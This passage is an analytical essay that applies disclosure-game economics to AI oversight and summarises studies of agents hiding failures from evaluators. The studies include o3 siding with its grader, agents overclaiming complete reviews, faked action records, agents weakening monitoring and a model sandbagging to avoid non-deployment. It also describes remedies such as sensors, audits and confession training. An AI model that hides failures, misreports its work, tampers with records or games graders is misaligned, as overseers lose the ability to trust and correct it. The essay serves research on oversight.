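In another example, the agent installs Python, worth 1 point, and can then try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. Success brings the total to 6, and failure brings it to 0. By default the log records only errors, so a failed installation appears in it but a successful one leaves no entry. The agent can also turn on detailed logging, which shows that the installation succeeded but fills the log with text the evaluator doesn't want to read. The total for a success is then 6 − r, where r is the penalty for the extra text.

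When the log says nothing about NumPy, the evaluator believes with probability d that the agent installed it quietly. The rating for that log is 1 + 5d, and an agent that skips NumPy gets it every time. If an installation succeeds with probability p, detailed logging earns an average of p(6 − r). Skipping therefore beats detailed logging if 1 + 5d > p(6 − r), or

d > (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5.

With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the threshold is 0.3.

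| | True value | Rating if d = 0.9 | Rating if d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Install quietly | 3 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Install with detailed logging | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The agent learns to skip the work if the evaluator is trusting, and to produce unwanted detail if the evaluator is suspicious. The quiet installation is best, but no belief in between leads the agent to choose it, because it earns the same rating as skipping when it succeeds and a lower one when it fails. The preventive maintenance in an earlier section had a similar problem, but the overseer could support prevention by expecting it. Expecting the quiet installation would not help, because an agent that cares only about its rating can do nothing and let the evaluator assume that the installation succeeded.

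Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds by training small agents on the choices of a simulated evaluator. The results matched the theory exactly for CUDA. For NumPy, they matched except in four settings, where the agent used detailed logging although the theory predicted it would skip the installation.

### Modeling what the evaluator can see

Part of the problem is that the training system interprets the evaluator's choices as if the evaluator saw everything. Lang and colleagues corrected this by giving the system the evaluator's exact beliefs about each log, so it could look for values that would explain the evaluator's choices given those beliefs. They tested this in four cases, all with r = 1.

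| Case | Standard RLHF | RLHF that models the evaluator's view | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, success 50% likely, h = 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors | Logs errors |
| CUDA, success 10% likely, h = 0.9 | Logs errors | Stops after the driver | Stops after the driver |
| NumPy, success 50% likely, d = 0.9 | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, success 50% likely, d = 0.1 | Logs in detail | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

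The corrected method found the best policy in three of four cases, while standard RLHF found it in none. The corrected method failed in the remaining case because the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether error logging is on or off, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each is. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, the same choices fit a value of 10 for each, or 0 for a success with logging on and 20 for one with it off. A training system that adopted the second pair of values would teach the agent to hide errors.

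Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity, and define it as the set of changes to the values that would leave the evaluator's expected value for every log the same. The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The training system can get the value of skipping from other logs that the evaluator can interpret with certainty, then work out the value of a quiet success from the rating of the log that skipping and quiet success share. Ambiguity remains in both CUDA cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second to luck. Their theory therefore guarantees the result only in the two NumPy cases.

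Lang and colleagues construct an example of dangerous ambiguity, in which values that fit the evaluator's choices perfectly lead to a worse policy than standard RLHF would. The method also needs to know the evaluator's beliefs, which differ from person to person. When there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small errors. But evaluators judging a complicated job do not form beliefs about every detail, so Lang and colleagues suggest modeling what evaluators expect about the features that matter to them.

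Sometimes no reward based on the log can make an agent choose the best action. Suppose a full overhaul leaves a "clean" entry on 95% of nights, and on the other nights breaks something and leaves a "fault" entry. A cosmetic patch always leaves a "clean" entry. If a "clean" entry earns more than a "fault" entry, the agent learns to do the patch. If it earns less, the agent learns to break things. Even if the overhaul is by far the best option, no way of scoring the two entries would make the agent choose it. Lang and colleagues give an abstract example with this structure.

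### A belief that does not respond to the agent

In the equilibria of earlier sections, the overseer's belief about silence had to match the agent's behavior. RLHF doesn't enforce this match. The reward model learns from comparisons that reflect whatever the evaluator believed about silence, and it then stays fixed while the agent changes. The evaluator's average rating can therefore be too high or too low, as it was for the naive overseers who ignored silence.

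Lang and colleagues also consider an evaluator who knows the agent's policy and reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. J_obs then equals J, by the law of iterated expectations, so training would find the truly best policy even with a poor log.

Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The evaluator would need to know how the agent behaves in every situation, how likely each action is to succeed and how each outcome appears in the log, and would have to revise all of its ratings whenever training changed the agent. Someone who knew that much could calculate each policy's average result without the log.

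It also asks for more than an equilibrium does, since an overseer in equilibrium would not notice a secret switch of policy. Take the CUDA installation that succeeds 10% of the time, and suppose the evaluator correctly expects the agent to stop after the driver. The driver-only log then earns a 1. If the agent secretly tries the installation and hides any failure, its average rating is

0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2,

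although the true value of its work falls from 1 to −3.4. The best policy is therefore not an equilibrium, for the same reason that the maintenance agent abandoned the safe method for the risky one. An evaluator who saw the switch would lower the rating to −3.4, and the agent would have no reason to make it.

Updating the evaluator's belief between rounds of training can still help. In the case with a 50% chance of success, an evaluator who learned that the agent always hides failures would rate the driver-only log at −5, which is worse than the −4 for a logged failure. The next round would therefore train the agent to log its errors. The evaluator would then have to stay suspicious even after driver-only logs stopped appearing, because if h fell below 83%, the agent would again get a higher rating by hiding failures.

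### When an assistant with the right goals hides information

An agent trained to maximize J_obs hides information because its goal differs from the overseer's. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI assistant with exactly the same goal as the human would ever hide information too. In their model, the two share a payoff, but only the human knows what it depends on, and each may see things the other cannot.

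Such an assistant often reveals its errors. In one example, it can install CUDA with logging on or off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it did not. Without a log, running the experiment loses 0.5 points on average, so the human does not run it. With a log, the human runs it only after a success and gains 0.5 points on average, so the assistant turns logging on. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no information the human lacks never needs to interfere with what the human sees, if the human plays optimally.

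The result changes when the assistant has private information. Suppose the human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. The assistant knows which versions will work with the other software on the machine, but can only convey this by removing versions from the list. It should remove the ones that will not work, so that any version the human picks will work. Every optimal solution in this example requires the assistant to hide something.

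In decision theory, a person deciding alone never expects to do worse with more information. Emmons and colleagues resolve the apparent conflict with this result by distinguishing the assistant's single action from its whole policy. Someone who knew only that the assistant had removed some versions would learn less from the short list than from the full one, but someone who also knew its rule for removing them would learn which versions work, which the full list does not show. They prove that there is always an optimal solution in which the assistant's policy, judged as a whole, does not reduce the human's information. The assistant also has no need to hide anything if it can send messages freely, although real messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

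These reassuring results assume that the human responds optimally. Suppose the human must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual page shows which setting is right and how much it is worth, while a short summary shows only which is right. Suppose also that the human makes more mistakes when the stakes seem small, following the probability formula for RLHF evaluators with β = 1. The average payoff is then 3.86 with the manual page and 3.93 with the summary. The summary is better because the human always thinks about 4 points are at stake and so seldom makes a mistake. The assistant may also hide or alter information to learn what the human wants. In one example, it disguises one of two similar computers as a different type, so that the human's choice between them reveals which type they prefer.

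Emmons and colleagues measured the trade-off in a simulated game with five products and no real people. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers, one that only the simulated human sees and one that only the assistant may see. The assistant can hide products, which steers the human away from bad ones but also wastes what the human knows about them. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, in effect making the choice itself. As the human chose more carefully, hiding products lowered the payoff more. An assistant with no private information lowered the payoff with every product it hid, while one with more private information did better by hiding more, up to a point.

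An overseer who finds a missing entry cannot conclude from that alone that the agent has bad goals. Knowing the agent's rule for leaving things out would help more.

### Language models that side with their grader

In 2024, Wen and colleagues found early evidence that RLHF can make language models better at convincing human evaluators without making their answers correspondingly more accurate.

Much training now relies on automated graders, such as tests that check whether a program runs. A model that does whatever the grader rewards behaves identically to one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two kinds of model apart by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents.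 One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its programming task only by using it.

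| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its developers would have shown the opposite pattern, because the leadership's wishes were always the reverse of the grader's. In a second test, which tempted models to falsify figures in a report, the gap also grew during training.

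The documents could have affected the two versions differently for an unrelated reason, so Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They used 14 sets of programming tasks to compare the model at four stages of training. On average, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the model's behavior changed much less over training. The trend was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the others.

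As in the maintenance example, the late version behaved like an agent that gives little weight to the true outcome. The experiment changed what the model thought the grader wanted but didn't vary what it thought the grader could see, so it does not show that the model would hide failures from a grader with a partial view. It shows only that the model had come to care about the grader's verdict, which would give it a reason to hide them.

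### Agents that leave out what they did not do

In Lang and colleagues' model, the log depends only on what happened, and the agent never describes its own work. Real agents usually finish a job by writing a summary, which may be all the user reads.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared these summaries with complete records of what the agents did. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, for instance to find security problems in a billing service, and to state the scope of their review. All the files fit within each model's memory, and nothing prevented the agents from reading them. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

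Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. In those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review 53% of the time, did not mention the gap 27% of the time, and admitted it only 20% of the time. The rate of misleading summaries ranged from 59% of incomplete runs for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and more capable models were no more honest.

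Models misled in different ways. When Grok-4.6 left files unread, it stayed silent about the gap 66% of the time and made a false claim 10% of the time. Claude Opus 5 never stayed silent about a gap, but it made a false claim 59% of the time. Distrusting silence would protect a user against Grok's omissions but not against false claims. Among runs in which the agent admitted no gap, it had opened every file in only 37%. A rational overseer would therefore give little weight to a summary that mentions no gap.

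The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, partly because many of these admissions came from a review of mathematical proofs, where the defects were especially hard to find. In a separate experiment, agents opened more files when they were required to delegate part of the work. When some files still went unread, at least 83% of each model's summaries omitted this.

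Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so these rates do not apply to agents' work in general. They suggest that training rewards a report that claims success more than one that admits a gap, since claiming to have finished a tedious job takes much less work than finishing it. They also suggest that training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported, and so never learned the difference between finishing and claiming to have finished. Their experiment tests neither explanation. OpenAI, however, has blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

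Other tests make the work impossible instead of tedious. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), all 11 agents tested sometimes concealed failures when working under constraints, and several passed off a file they had created as one they had downloaded. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) reports that false claims of completion rose from 6% to 64% across nine systems when the researchers took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The researchers made both changes at once, so the result does not show which mattered more.

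*DecepEval* (2026) found that agents deceived more often when researchers gave them an incentive to do so than under neutral conditions. In one run, an agent recognized that it could not reach the system where it was supposed to cancel a set of login credentials, but still reported the job as complete. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested nine models and found that deception was most common when agents received orders from an authority or had to work with corrupted tools or files. Most of the nine falsified results more often than they concealed them or made them vague. The models of selective disclosure therefore cover only part of the problem, because in them the agent can withhold entries but not invent them.

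In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes, from informal experience, AI systems that oversell their work and fail to mention problems, mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check. The theory predicts this pattern, because an evaluator's view is most limited on those tasks.

A full transcript would expose most of these false reports, but only if the agent cannot tamper with it. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis by METR, which evaluates AI systems, of an incident in which agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its monitoring of their work.

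## What the overseer can change

The choice between a safe and a risky method is a simple test for remedies. The safe method always yields 40, and the risky one yields 60 or 0 with equal probability. Half of all jobs leave an entry, and the agent cares only about its rating (α = 0). Without a remedy, the agent uses the risky method and its work averages 30. The overseer could let someone else report on the job, keep its own record, fix the rewards in advance, or give the agent a reason to admit its failures.

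### A rival who gains from bad news

Ben-Porath and colleagues add to their model a second reporter who gains when the agent's rating falls, such as a politician's election opponent or a manager who hopes to take over a colleague's project. For the maintenance agent, this rival could be a technician who wants its job. The rival can show or withhold an entry but, like the agent, cannot forge one.

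The agent shows any result better than x̂, the rating the overseer gives when nothing is reported, and the rival shows any result worse than x̂. The overseer therefore sees a good result when the agent has evidence of it, and a bad one when the rival does. If each has evidence half the time, good and bad results are equally likely to reach the overseer, just as if the log recorded half of all jobs and the overseer saw every entry.

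Suppose the overseer expects the safe method, so x̂ is 40. If the agent secretly switches to the risky method, the overseer learns the result on half the nights, when it averages 30, and gives a 40 on the others. The agent's average rating is

0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 40 = 35,

compared with 40 for the safe method. Without the rival, the switch would have earned 45. The agent therefore stays with the safe method.

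For any set of methods, the agent chooses the first best whenever it and the rival are equally likely to have evidence, except in the degenerate case where α and both probabilities are zero. This is true whether or not the two tend to have evidence on the same nights. An overseer could therefore equalize their access by giving the rival a copy of the agent's log.

A less well-informed rival may be enough. In the example, the risky method gains the agent 20 points when a 60 is revealed and loses it 40 when a 0 is revealed. Since the loss is twice the gain, the rival needs to have evidence only half as often as the agent does, on a quarter of nights.

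A rival who is better informed than the agent causes the opposite problem. The agent avoids risk even when the risky method is better, because it can no longer prove its successes often enough to make up for the failures the rival exposes. The table shows the average quality of the agent's work with the original methods and with a worse safe method that always yields 25.

| Who has evidence half the time | Safe method yields 40 | Safe method yields 25 |
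|---|---|---|
| Only the agent | 30 (risky) | 30 (risky) |
| Both | 40 (safe) | 30 (risky) |
| Only the rival | 40 (safe) | 25 (safe) |

Excessive caution can lose more value than excessive risk. If α is 0 and only the agent has evidence, its work is worth at least half of the first best. If only the rival has evidence, there is no such minimum. Suppose one method always yields 10, while another yields 100 or 0 with equal probability, and the rival always has evidence. If the overseer expects 10 and the agent switches to the second method, the rival reveals every 0 and hides every 100, so the agent's average rating falls from 10 to 5. The agent therefore stays with the method that yields 10, although the other averages 50.

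Unraveling doesn't rule this out, because the overseer doesn't know that the agent switched methods. The rival certainly has evidence, so the overseer takes its silence as proof that the result was as good as possible, but it believes that the best possible result is 10. There is a second equilibrium, in which the overseer expects the better method and takes the rival's silence as proof of a 100, so the agent has no reason to change.

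### A record the agent cannot touch

A suitable rival may not exist, or may make a deal with the agent. The overseer could instead install a sealed sensor that shows the quality of a job with the same probability r whether the job is good or bad. When the sensor shows nothing, the agent still decides what to report.

Let R be the agent's rating on a night when the sensor shows nothing. With the sensor, the agent's expected payoff from a job of quality x is

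αx + (1 − α)[rx + (1 − r)R] = [α + (1 − α)r]x + (1 − α)(1 − r)R.

The two weights on the right add up to 1, so the payoff is the same as in a game without a sensor but with a larger weight on the true outcome, α + (1 − α)r instead of α. The sensor's gaps are unrelated to quality, so on a blank night the overseer interprets silence as it would without a sensor. The two games therefore have the same equilibria. Ben-Porath and colleagues use similar algebra to show that a rival less informed than the agent raises the weight on the true outcome in the same way, and also makes the agent's own evidence count for less.

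With α = 0 and r = 0.25, the new weight is 0.25. By the earlier worst-case formula, (1 + √α)/2, this raises the guaranteed share of the first best from one half to three quarters.

| Chance r that the sensor shows the result | Lowest share of the first best, for any methods | Average quality with the safe and risky methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30 |
| 0.04 | 60% | 31.2 |
| 0.1 | 66% | 33 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 37.5 |
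| 1/3 | 79% | 40 |

The guarantee rises fastest at first, so even a sensor that catches one job in 25 is useful. In the example, the agent gambles less often as r increases and stops when r reaches one third.

A rival with evidence on a quarter of nights was enough to stop the gambling, but a sensor with the same coverage is not. The sensor also reveals some 60s that the agent couldn't have proved, which makes the risky method more attractive. But the sensor never makes the agent too cautious, however good it is.

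A sensor would also help with quiet prevention, the method from an earlier section that always yields 40 and leaves no entry. With α = 0.2, the agent could get stuck doing visible repairs that averaged 10. A sensor that measured the result on more than one night in sixteen would rule that out. The weight on the true outcome would then exceed 0.25, so prevention would earn the agent more than 0.25 × 40 = 10 even if the overseer rated silence at zero.

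All this assumes that the sensor is equally likely to capture every result of every method. If it missed some kinds of work, the agent would have a reason to choose them. The agent must also be unable to tamper with the sensor. Developers of AI systems cannot take this for granted, because some agents have faked records of their actions or weakened the monitoring of their work.

### The overseer's own test

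A simpler check might show only whether the job passes or fails. The pass mark then matters a great deal. Suppose the check always works, the pass mark is 30 and the overseer expects the safe method. An agent that switched to the risky method would fail the check whenever it got a 0, so it could no longer hide a failure. Its average rating would fall to 25, so it stays with the safe method.

Now suppose the mark is 50. The safe method fails this check, so the overseer rates a silent failure at 40. An agent that switches gets a 60 whenever it succeeds, because passing the check proves the success, and a 40 whenever it gets a 0 and stays silent. Its average rating is 50, compared with 45 without a check, so a check that identifies excellent work but doesn't distinguish adequate work from bad makes gambling more attractive.

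The overseer's test also affects what the agent reports about a finished job. Lichtig and Mass (2024), in *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games*, study an overseer whose test can give only a limited number of grades. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and half of all jobs leave an entry. Without a test, the agent hides every entry that shows quality below 41. If the overseer adds a pass/fail test, the most informative pass mark, given how the agent behaves, is also 41. With that mark, the overseer rates a silent agent 17 if the job fails the test and 66 if it passes.

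The agent now reports entries between 17 and 41, which it used to hide. But it hides entries between 41 and 66, because it knows the job will pass and earn a 66 if it stays silent. The two hidden ranges together are as wide as the single hidden range was without the test.

Making the pass mark partly random encourages the agent to report more. If a job of quality 50 is certain to pass, the agent earns 66 by staying silent. If the job has only a two-thirds chance of passing and the ratings stay the same, the agent earns just under 50 on average by staying silent, so it shows its entry. The ratings do change once the agent behaves differently, but Lichtig and Mass prove that in the best test, poor jobs always fail, good jobs always pass, and jobs in between have a chance of passing that is just low enough to make the agent report. They suggest bank stress tests as a real example of uncertain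 standards, since the US Federal Reserve keeps its models confidential.

The overseer has to commit to the random mark before the agent decides what to report, because once the agent has decided, the overseer would learn more about the silent jobs from a fixed mark.

### Fixing the rewards in advance

The overseer could also commit to rewards in advance. For example, it might promise a generous rating to an agent that reports a failure, or a harsh one to an agent that stays silent. Under fairly broad conditions, such promises do not benefit the overseer.

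Return to the jobs that are equally likely to be an 80 or a 20, half of which leave an entry. In a hundred nights, 50 jobs leave no entry and average 50, and 25 leave an entry that shows a 20. The overseer wants its ratings to be close to the truth, and large errors are disproportionately bad. Ideally, it would give a 50 to an agent with no entry and a 20 to one that reports a 20. But an agent with a 20 to show would then hide it. To get the failure reported, the overseer has to rate it at least as highly as silence. The best ratings that meet this condition are equal, at

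(50 × 50 + 25 × 20) / 75 = 40.

This is the same rating the agent got for silence without any promise. The overseer could get the agent to report its failures only by treating a reported failure exactly like silence.

Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, prove that the best rule an overseer could commit to gives the same outcome as equilibrium without commitment, under these conditions:

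- An agent can show all of its evidence or pass for an agent that has less.
- Every agent prefers a higher reward, whatever its evidence shows.
- For any group of agents that it cannot tell apart, the overseer has one ideal reward, and it does worse the further the actual reward is from the ideal in either direction.
- An agent that would gain nothing by withholding evidence shows all of it, and there is a tiny chance that any agent shows everything.

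The last condition rules out equilibria that depend on implausible suspicions about evidence nobody normally shows. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) reaches the same outcome by ruling out equilibria in which a group of agents could gain by changing their reports together. It shows that in nearly all such games, this leaves the outcome the overseer would have chosen if able to commit in advance.

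An earlier version of the paper, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), applies the result to the right to remain silent. US law does not let a jury hold a defendant's silence against them. Under the best rule in the model, the court draws the same inference from silence as a rational jury would, so Hart and colleagues argue that the law should allow that inference. Their argument is based only on how accurately the court treats defendants given their evidence, and leaves out other reasons for the right, such as protecting people from pressure to confess.

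The result depends on agents always wanting more. In a counterexample from the same paper, a dean sets a professor's salary. Half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60. The rest have evidence that they are worth 30, but want a salary close to 50 because a higher one brings unwanted duties. If the dean promises 75 to anyone who shows no evidence, the weaker professors reveal theirs and accept 30, since it is closer to 50 than 75 is. The dean overpays the stronger professors by 15, but without the promise every professor would get 45, which is wrong by 15 for both groups.

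### When the overseer can check only part of the job

Economists first noticed that commitment might be unnecessary while studying a different setting, where the overseer says yes or no and can examine only some of the facts. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) gives the example of an employer who has time to call only one of an applicant's two previous employers.

Suppose a maintenance job has two parts, each equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100. The overseer wants to approve the job if the average is at least 50, but can check only one part, which the agent picks. The agent picks the better part, so if the overseer approves the job whenever that part scores at least 50, it makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. Raising the standard to 67 reduces the error rate to one in six, and no other rule does better.

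The overseer doesn't need to commit to this standard. If an agent shows a 70, its other part scored no more than 70, and any score up to that is equally likely. The average is at least 50 if the other part scored 30 or more, which has a probability of 40/70, or 57%, so the overseer would approve the job anyway. If the agent shows a 60, the probability is only 20/60, or 33%, and the overseer would reject it. The break-even point is about 67.

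Random checks can help when two facts matter mainly in combination. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a judge wants to release a suspect only if two witnesses contradict each other, but can investigate only one of them. Each witness is equally likely to give any of three accounts, and the suspect's lawyer, who knows both accounts, describes them to the judge. If the judge checks a random witness and releases the suspect whenever the lawyer described that account correctly, the decision is wrong one time in six, compared with two times in nine under the best rule without randomization. Randomization helps because a lawyer who invents a contradiction has to misdescribe at least one account without knowing which one the judge will check.

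*A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) extends the result to agents who choose which facts to present. If there are finitely many possible situations and the overseer can only accept or reject, it would follow any optimal rule even if it hadn't committed to it in advance.

A third response can change this. In an adaptation of their counterexample, 40% of jobs deserve an A and leave no entry, while 60% deserve a B and leave an entry that the agent can hide. The overseer gains 1 for a correct grade, loses 1 for a wrong one, and gets 0 for giving no grade. Every agent prefers an A to a B and a B to no grade. If the overseer promises to give silent agents no grade, all the agents with B jobs report their entries, and the overseer averages 0.6. But then every silent agent deserves an A, so the overseer would want to break its promise. If the agents expect that,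 those with B jobs hide their entries, and the overseer can average no more than 0.2.

An overseer with its own test can gain from commitment too. In Lichtig and Mass's model, the best rule overrates some of the jobs the agent reports and underrates silence. If half of all jobs leave an entry, an agent that reports a job 5 points above the midpoint between the two ratings for silence gets a rating 10 points above that midpoint.

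### Promises that change the work

As Arieli and Stewart point out, this line of research takes the agent's evidence as given. An agent that has finished its job can only show or hide what it has, so a promise can change its reports but not its work. When the agent has yet to choose between the safe and risky methods, a promise can also change which one it uses, and therefore what results it has to report.

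Suppose the overseer promises to rate a reported 60 as a 40, to rate a reported 40 accurately, and to give a 36 when the agent reports nothing. The safe method then gets the agent an average rating of 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 36 = 38. The risky method gives it something to report on only a quarter of nights, so its average rating is 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 36 = 37. The agent chooses the safe method, and the average quality of its work rises from 30 to 40.

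The overseer would rather not keep this promise. If the agent uses the safe method, a silent job is worth 40, not 36, and if a 60 ever appeared, the evidence would prove it. But if the agent expected accurate ratings, it would go back to gambling. The equivalence between commitment and equilibrium therefore fails here, even though the agent always wants a higher rating and cannot forge evidence. Similarly, Herresthal's bold agent would test openly only if the overseer promised to overlook inconclusive results.

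The cap on rewards does the most to stop the agent from gambling. Without it, the overseer would have to give silence a 20 or less, which would be unfair to an agent whose log had a gap. But the cap also removes the reward for real improvement. If someone invented a method that always yielded 50, the agent would gain nothing by adopting it. To set the cap well, the overseer needs to know how good the best available method is.

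### Paying for admissions

Law enforcement agencies face a related problem with polluters and other offenders who can report themselves. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell propose letting offenders who come forward pay a fixed penalty, equal to or slightly below what they would pay on average if they kept quiet and risked being caught.

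Suppose the overseer expects the safe method and gives a score of 40 when the agent reports nothing. It also audits a quarter of the silent nights by reading the log, and takes 100 points from any agent that withheld a 0. An agent that hides a failure therefore loses 25 points on average. The overseer now lets the agent admit a failure with a fixed deduction from the 40 points it would have received for silence.

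An agent that secretly uses the risky method has a recorded failure on a quarter of nights. Its average payoff is therefore 45 minus a quarter of what it loses for each recorded failure.

| Price of admitting a failure | What the agent does with a recorded failure | Average payoff from gambling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Admits it | 45 |
| 10 | Admits it | 42.5 |
| 24 | Admits it | 39 |
| 50 | Hides it and risks an audit | 38.75 |

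The safe method earns 40, so the agent does better by gambling if the penalty for a reported failure is below 20. If the penalty is above 25, the agent prefers to hide its failures. Between 20 and 25, it has no reason to gamble, and if a job fails anyway, it has a reason to report the failure.

If the penalty for a confessed failure is 24 points, the offer barely weakens the deterrent, and it has two advantages that Kaplow and Shavell emphasize. First, the overseer does fewer audits, because it does not need to investigate anyone who has already confessed. If agents report no failure on 60 nights in a hundred, and 20 of those nights conceal one, the overseer has to audit 15. Once agents admit those failures, only 40 nights remain without a reported failure, and it audits 10. Second, the agent loses a certain 24 points instead of running a one-in-four risk of losing 100, which matters if it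 dislikes risk. In maintenance, the overseer can also repair the machine before it breaks down.

The overseer has to keep auditing even after the audits stop finding anything. If every agent admits its failures, auditing a night with no reported failures looks like a waste of money. But if the overseer stops, agents can hide failures without penalty, and they will stop admitting them. The overseer therefore needs to commit to the audits as well as to the price.

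### Training language models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that rewarded a version of GPT-5 Thinking for honest admissions during training. After the model answers a request, it receives a further message requesting a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps whatever reward it gained by cheating.

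OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior, such as breaking instructions or exploiting flaws in a grader. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. Because this figure also depends on how often the model misbehaved, it is not the share of misbehavior that went unreported. OpenAI attributes almost all missed confessions to genuine confusion, for instance about ambiguous instructions.

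To test whether a model would learn to fake its confessions as well as its answers, OpenAI trained one with a deliberately weak grader that scored both. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by writing the required number after each sentence, whatever the sentence's real length. As training went on, the grader caught fewer of these failures in the answers, but the model confessed to them more often, eventually almost every time.

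*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that cheats on a task might still confess honestly. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns the higher reward. A false confession might also fool the grader half the time, but the model can easily show how it cheated, and the grader can easily check that. If an honest confession convinces the grader more than half the time, honesty earns the higher reward for the confession.

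This explanation suggests that the method works best when the model knows what it did wrong and can point to the evidence. It might not work when a failure is subtle, because a grader may find an honest account of it no more convincing than a claim that nothing went wrong.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but after misbehaving, the trained model was more likely to say clearly that it had broken an instruction. The model may have become more honest, or only more thorough. The tests tempted it to misbehave in its answers, not to lie in its confessions, so they provide little evidence about how a model would confess if it had something to gain by lying.

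The results were worse on one test, where the model was told that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Some models deliberately give wrong answers in this situation. After training, the model often confessed that its answers were wrong but did not say that it had been trying to stay below the threshold.

The model loses no reward by confessing, which corresponds to a price of zero in the maintenance example. At that price, the agent admitted its failures but still gained by gambling. OpenAI likewise describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behavior, not to prevent it. If developers lowered the reward for an answer whenever the model confessed to cheating, they would discourage cheating but also give the model a reason to hide it. Kaplow and Shavell's solution would require independent checks, so that hiding the cheating lowered the model's expected reward more than confessing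 did.

Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Barak and colleagues gave an automated monitor the confession, the chain of thought or both. In many tests, the monitor did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, although in some cases confessions helped. Many of these tests measured whether a hint had influenced the model, and a confession about broken instructions may not mention that influence. Confessions still worked when the model wrote no chain of thought, so they may remain useful if future models' reasoning becomes harder to read. But a confession follows a fixed format, and a model may honestly answer every question in it without revealing a problem nobody thought to ask about.
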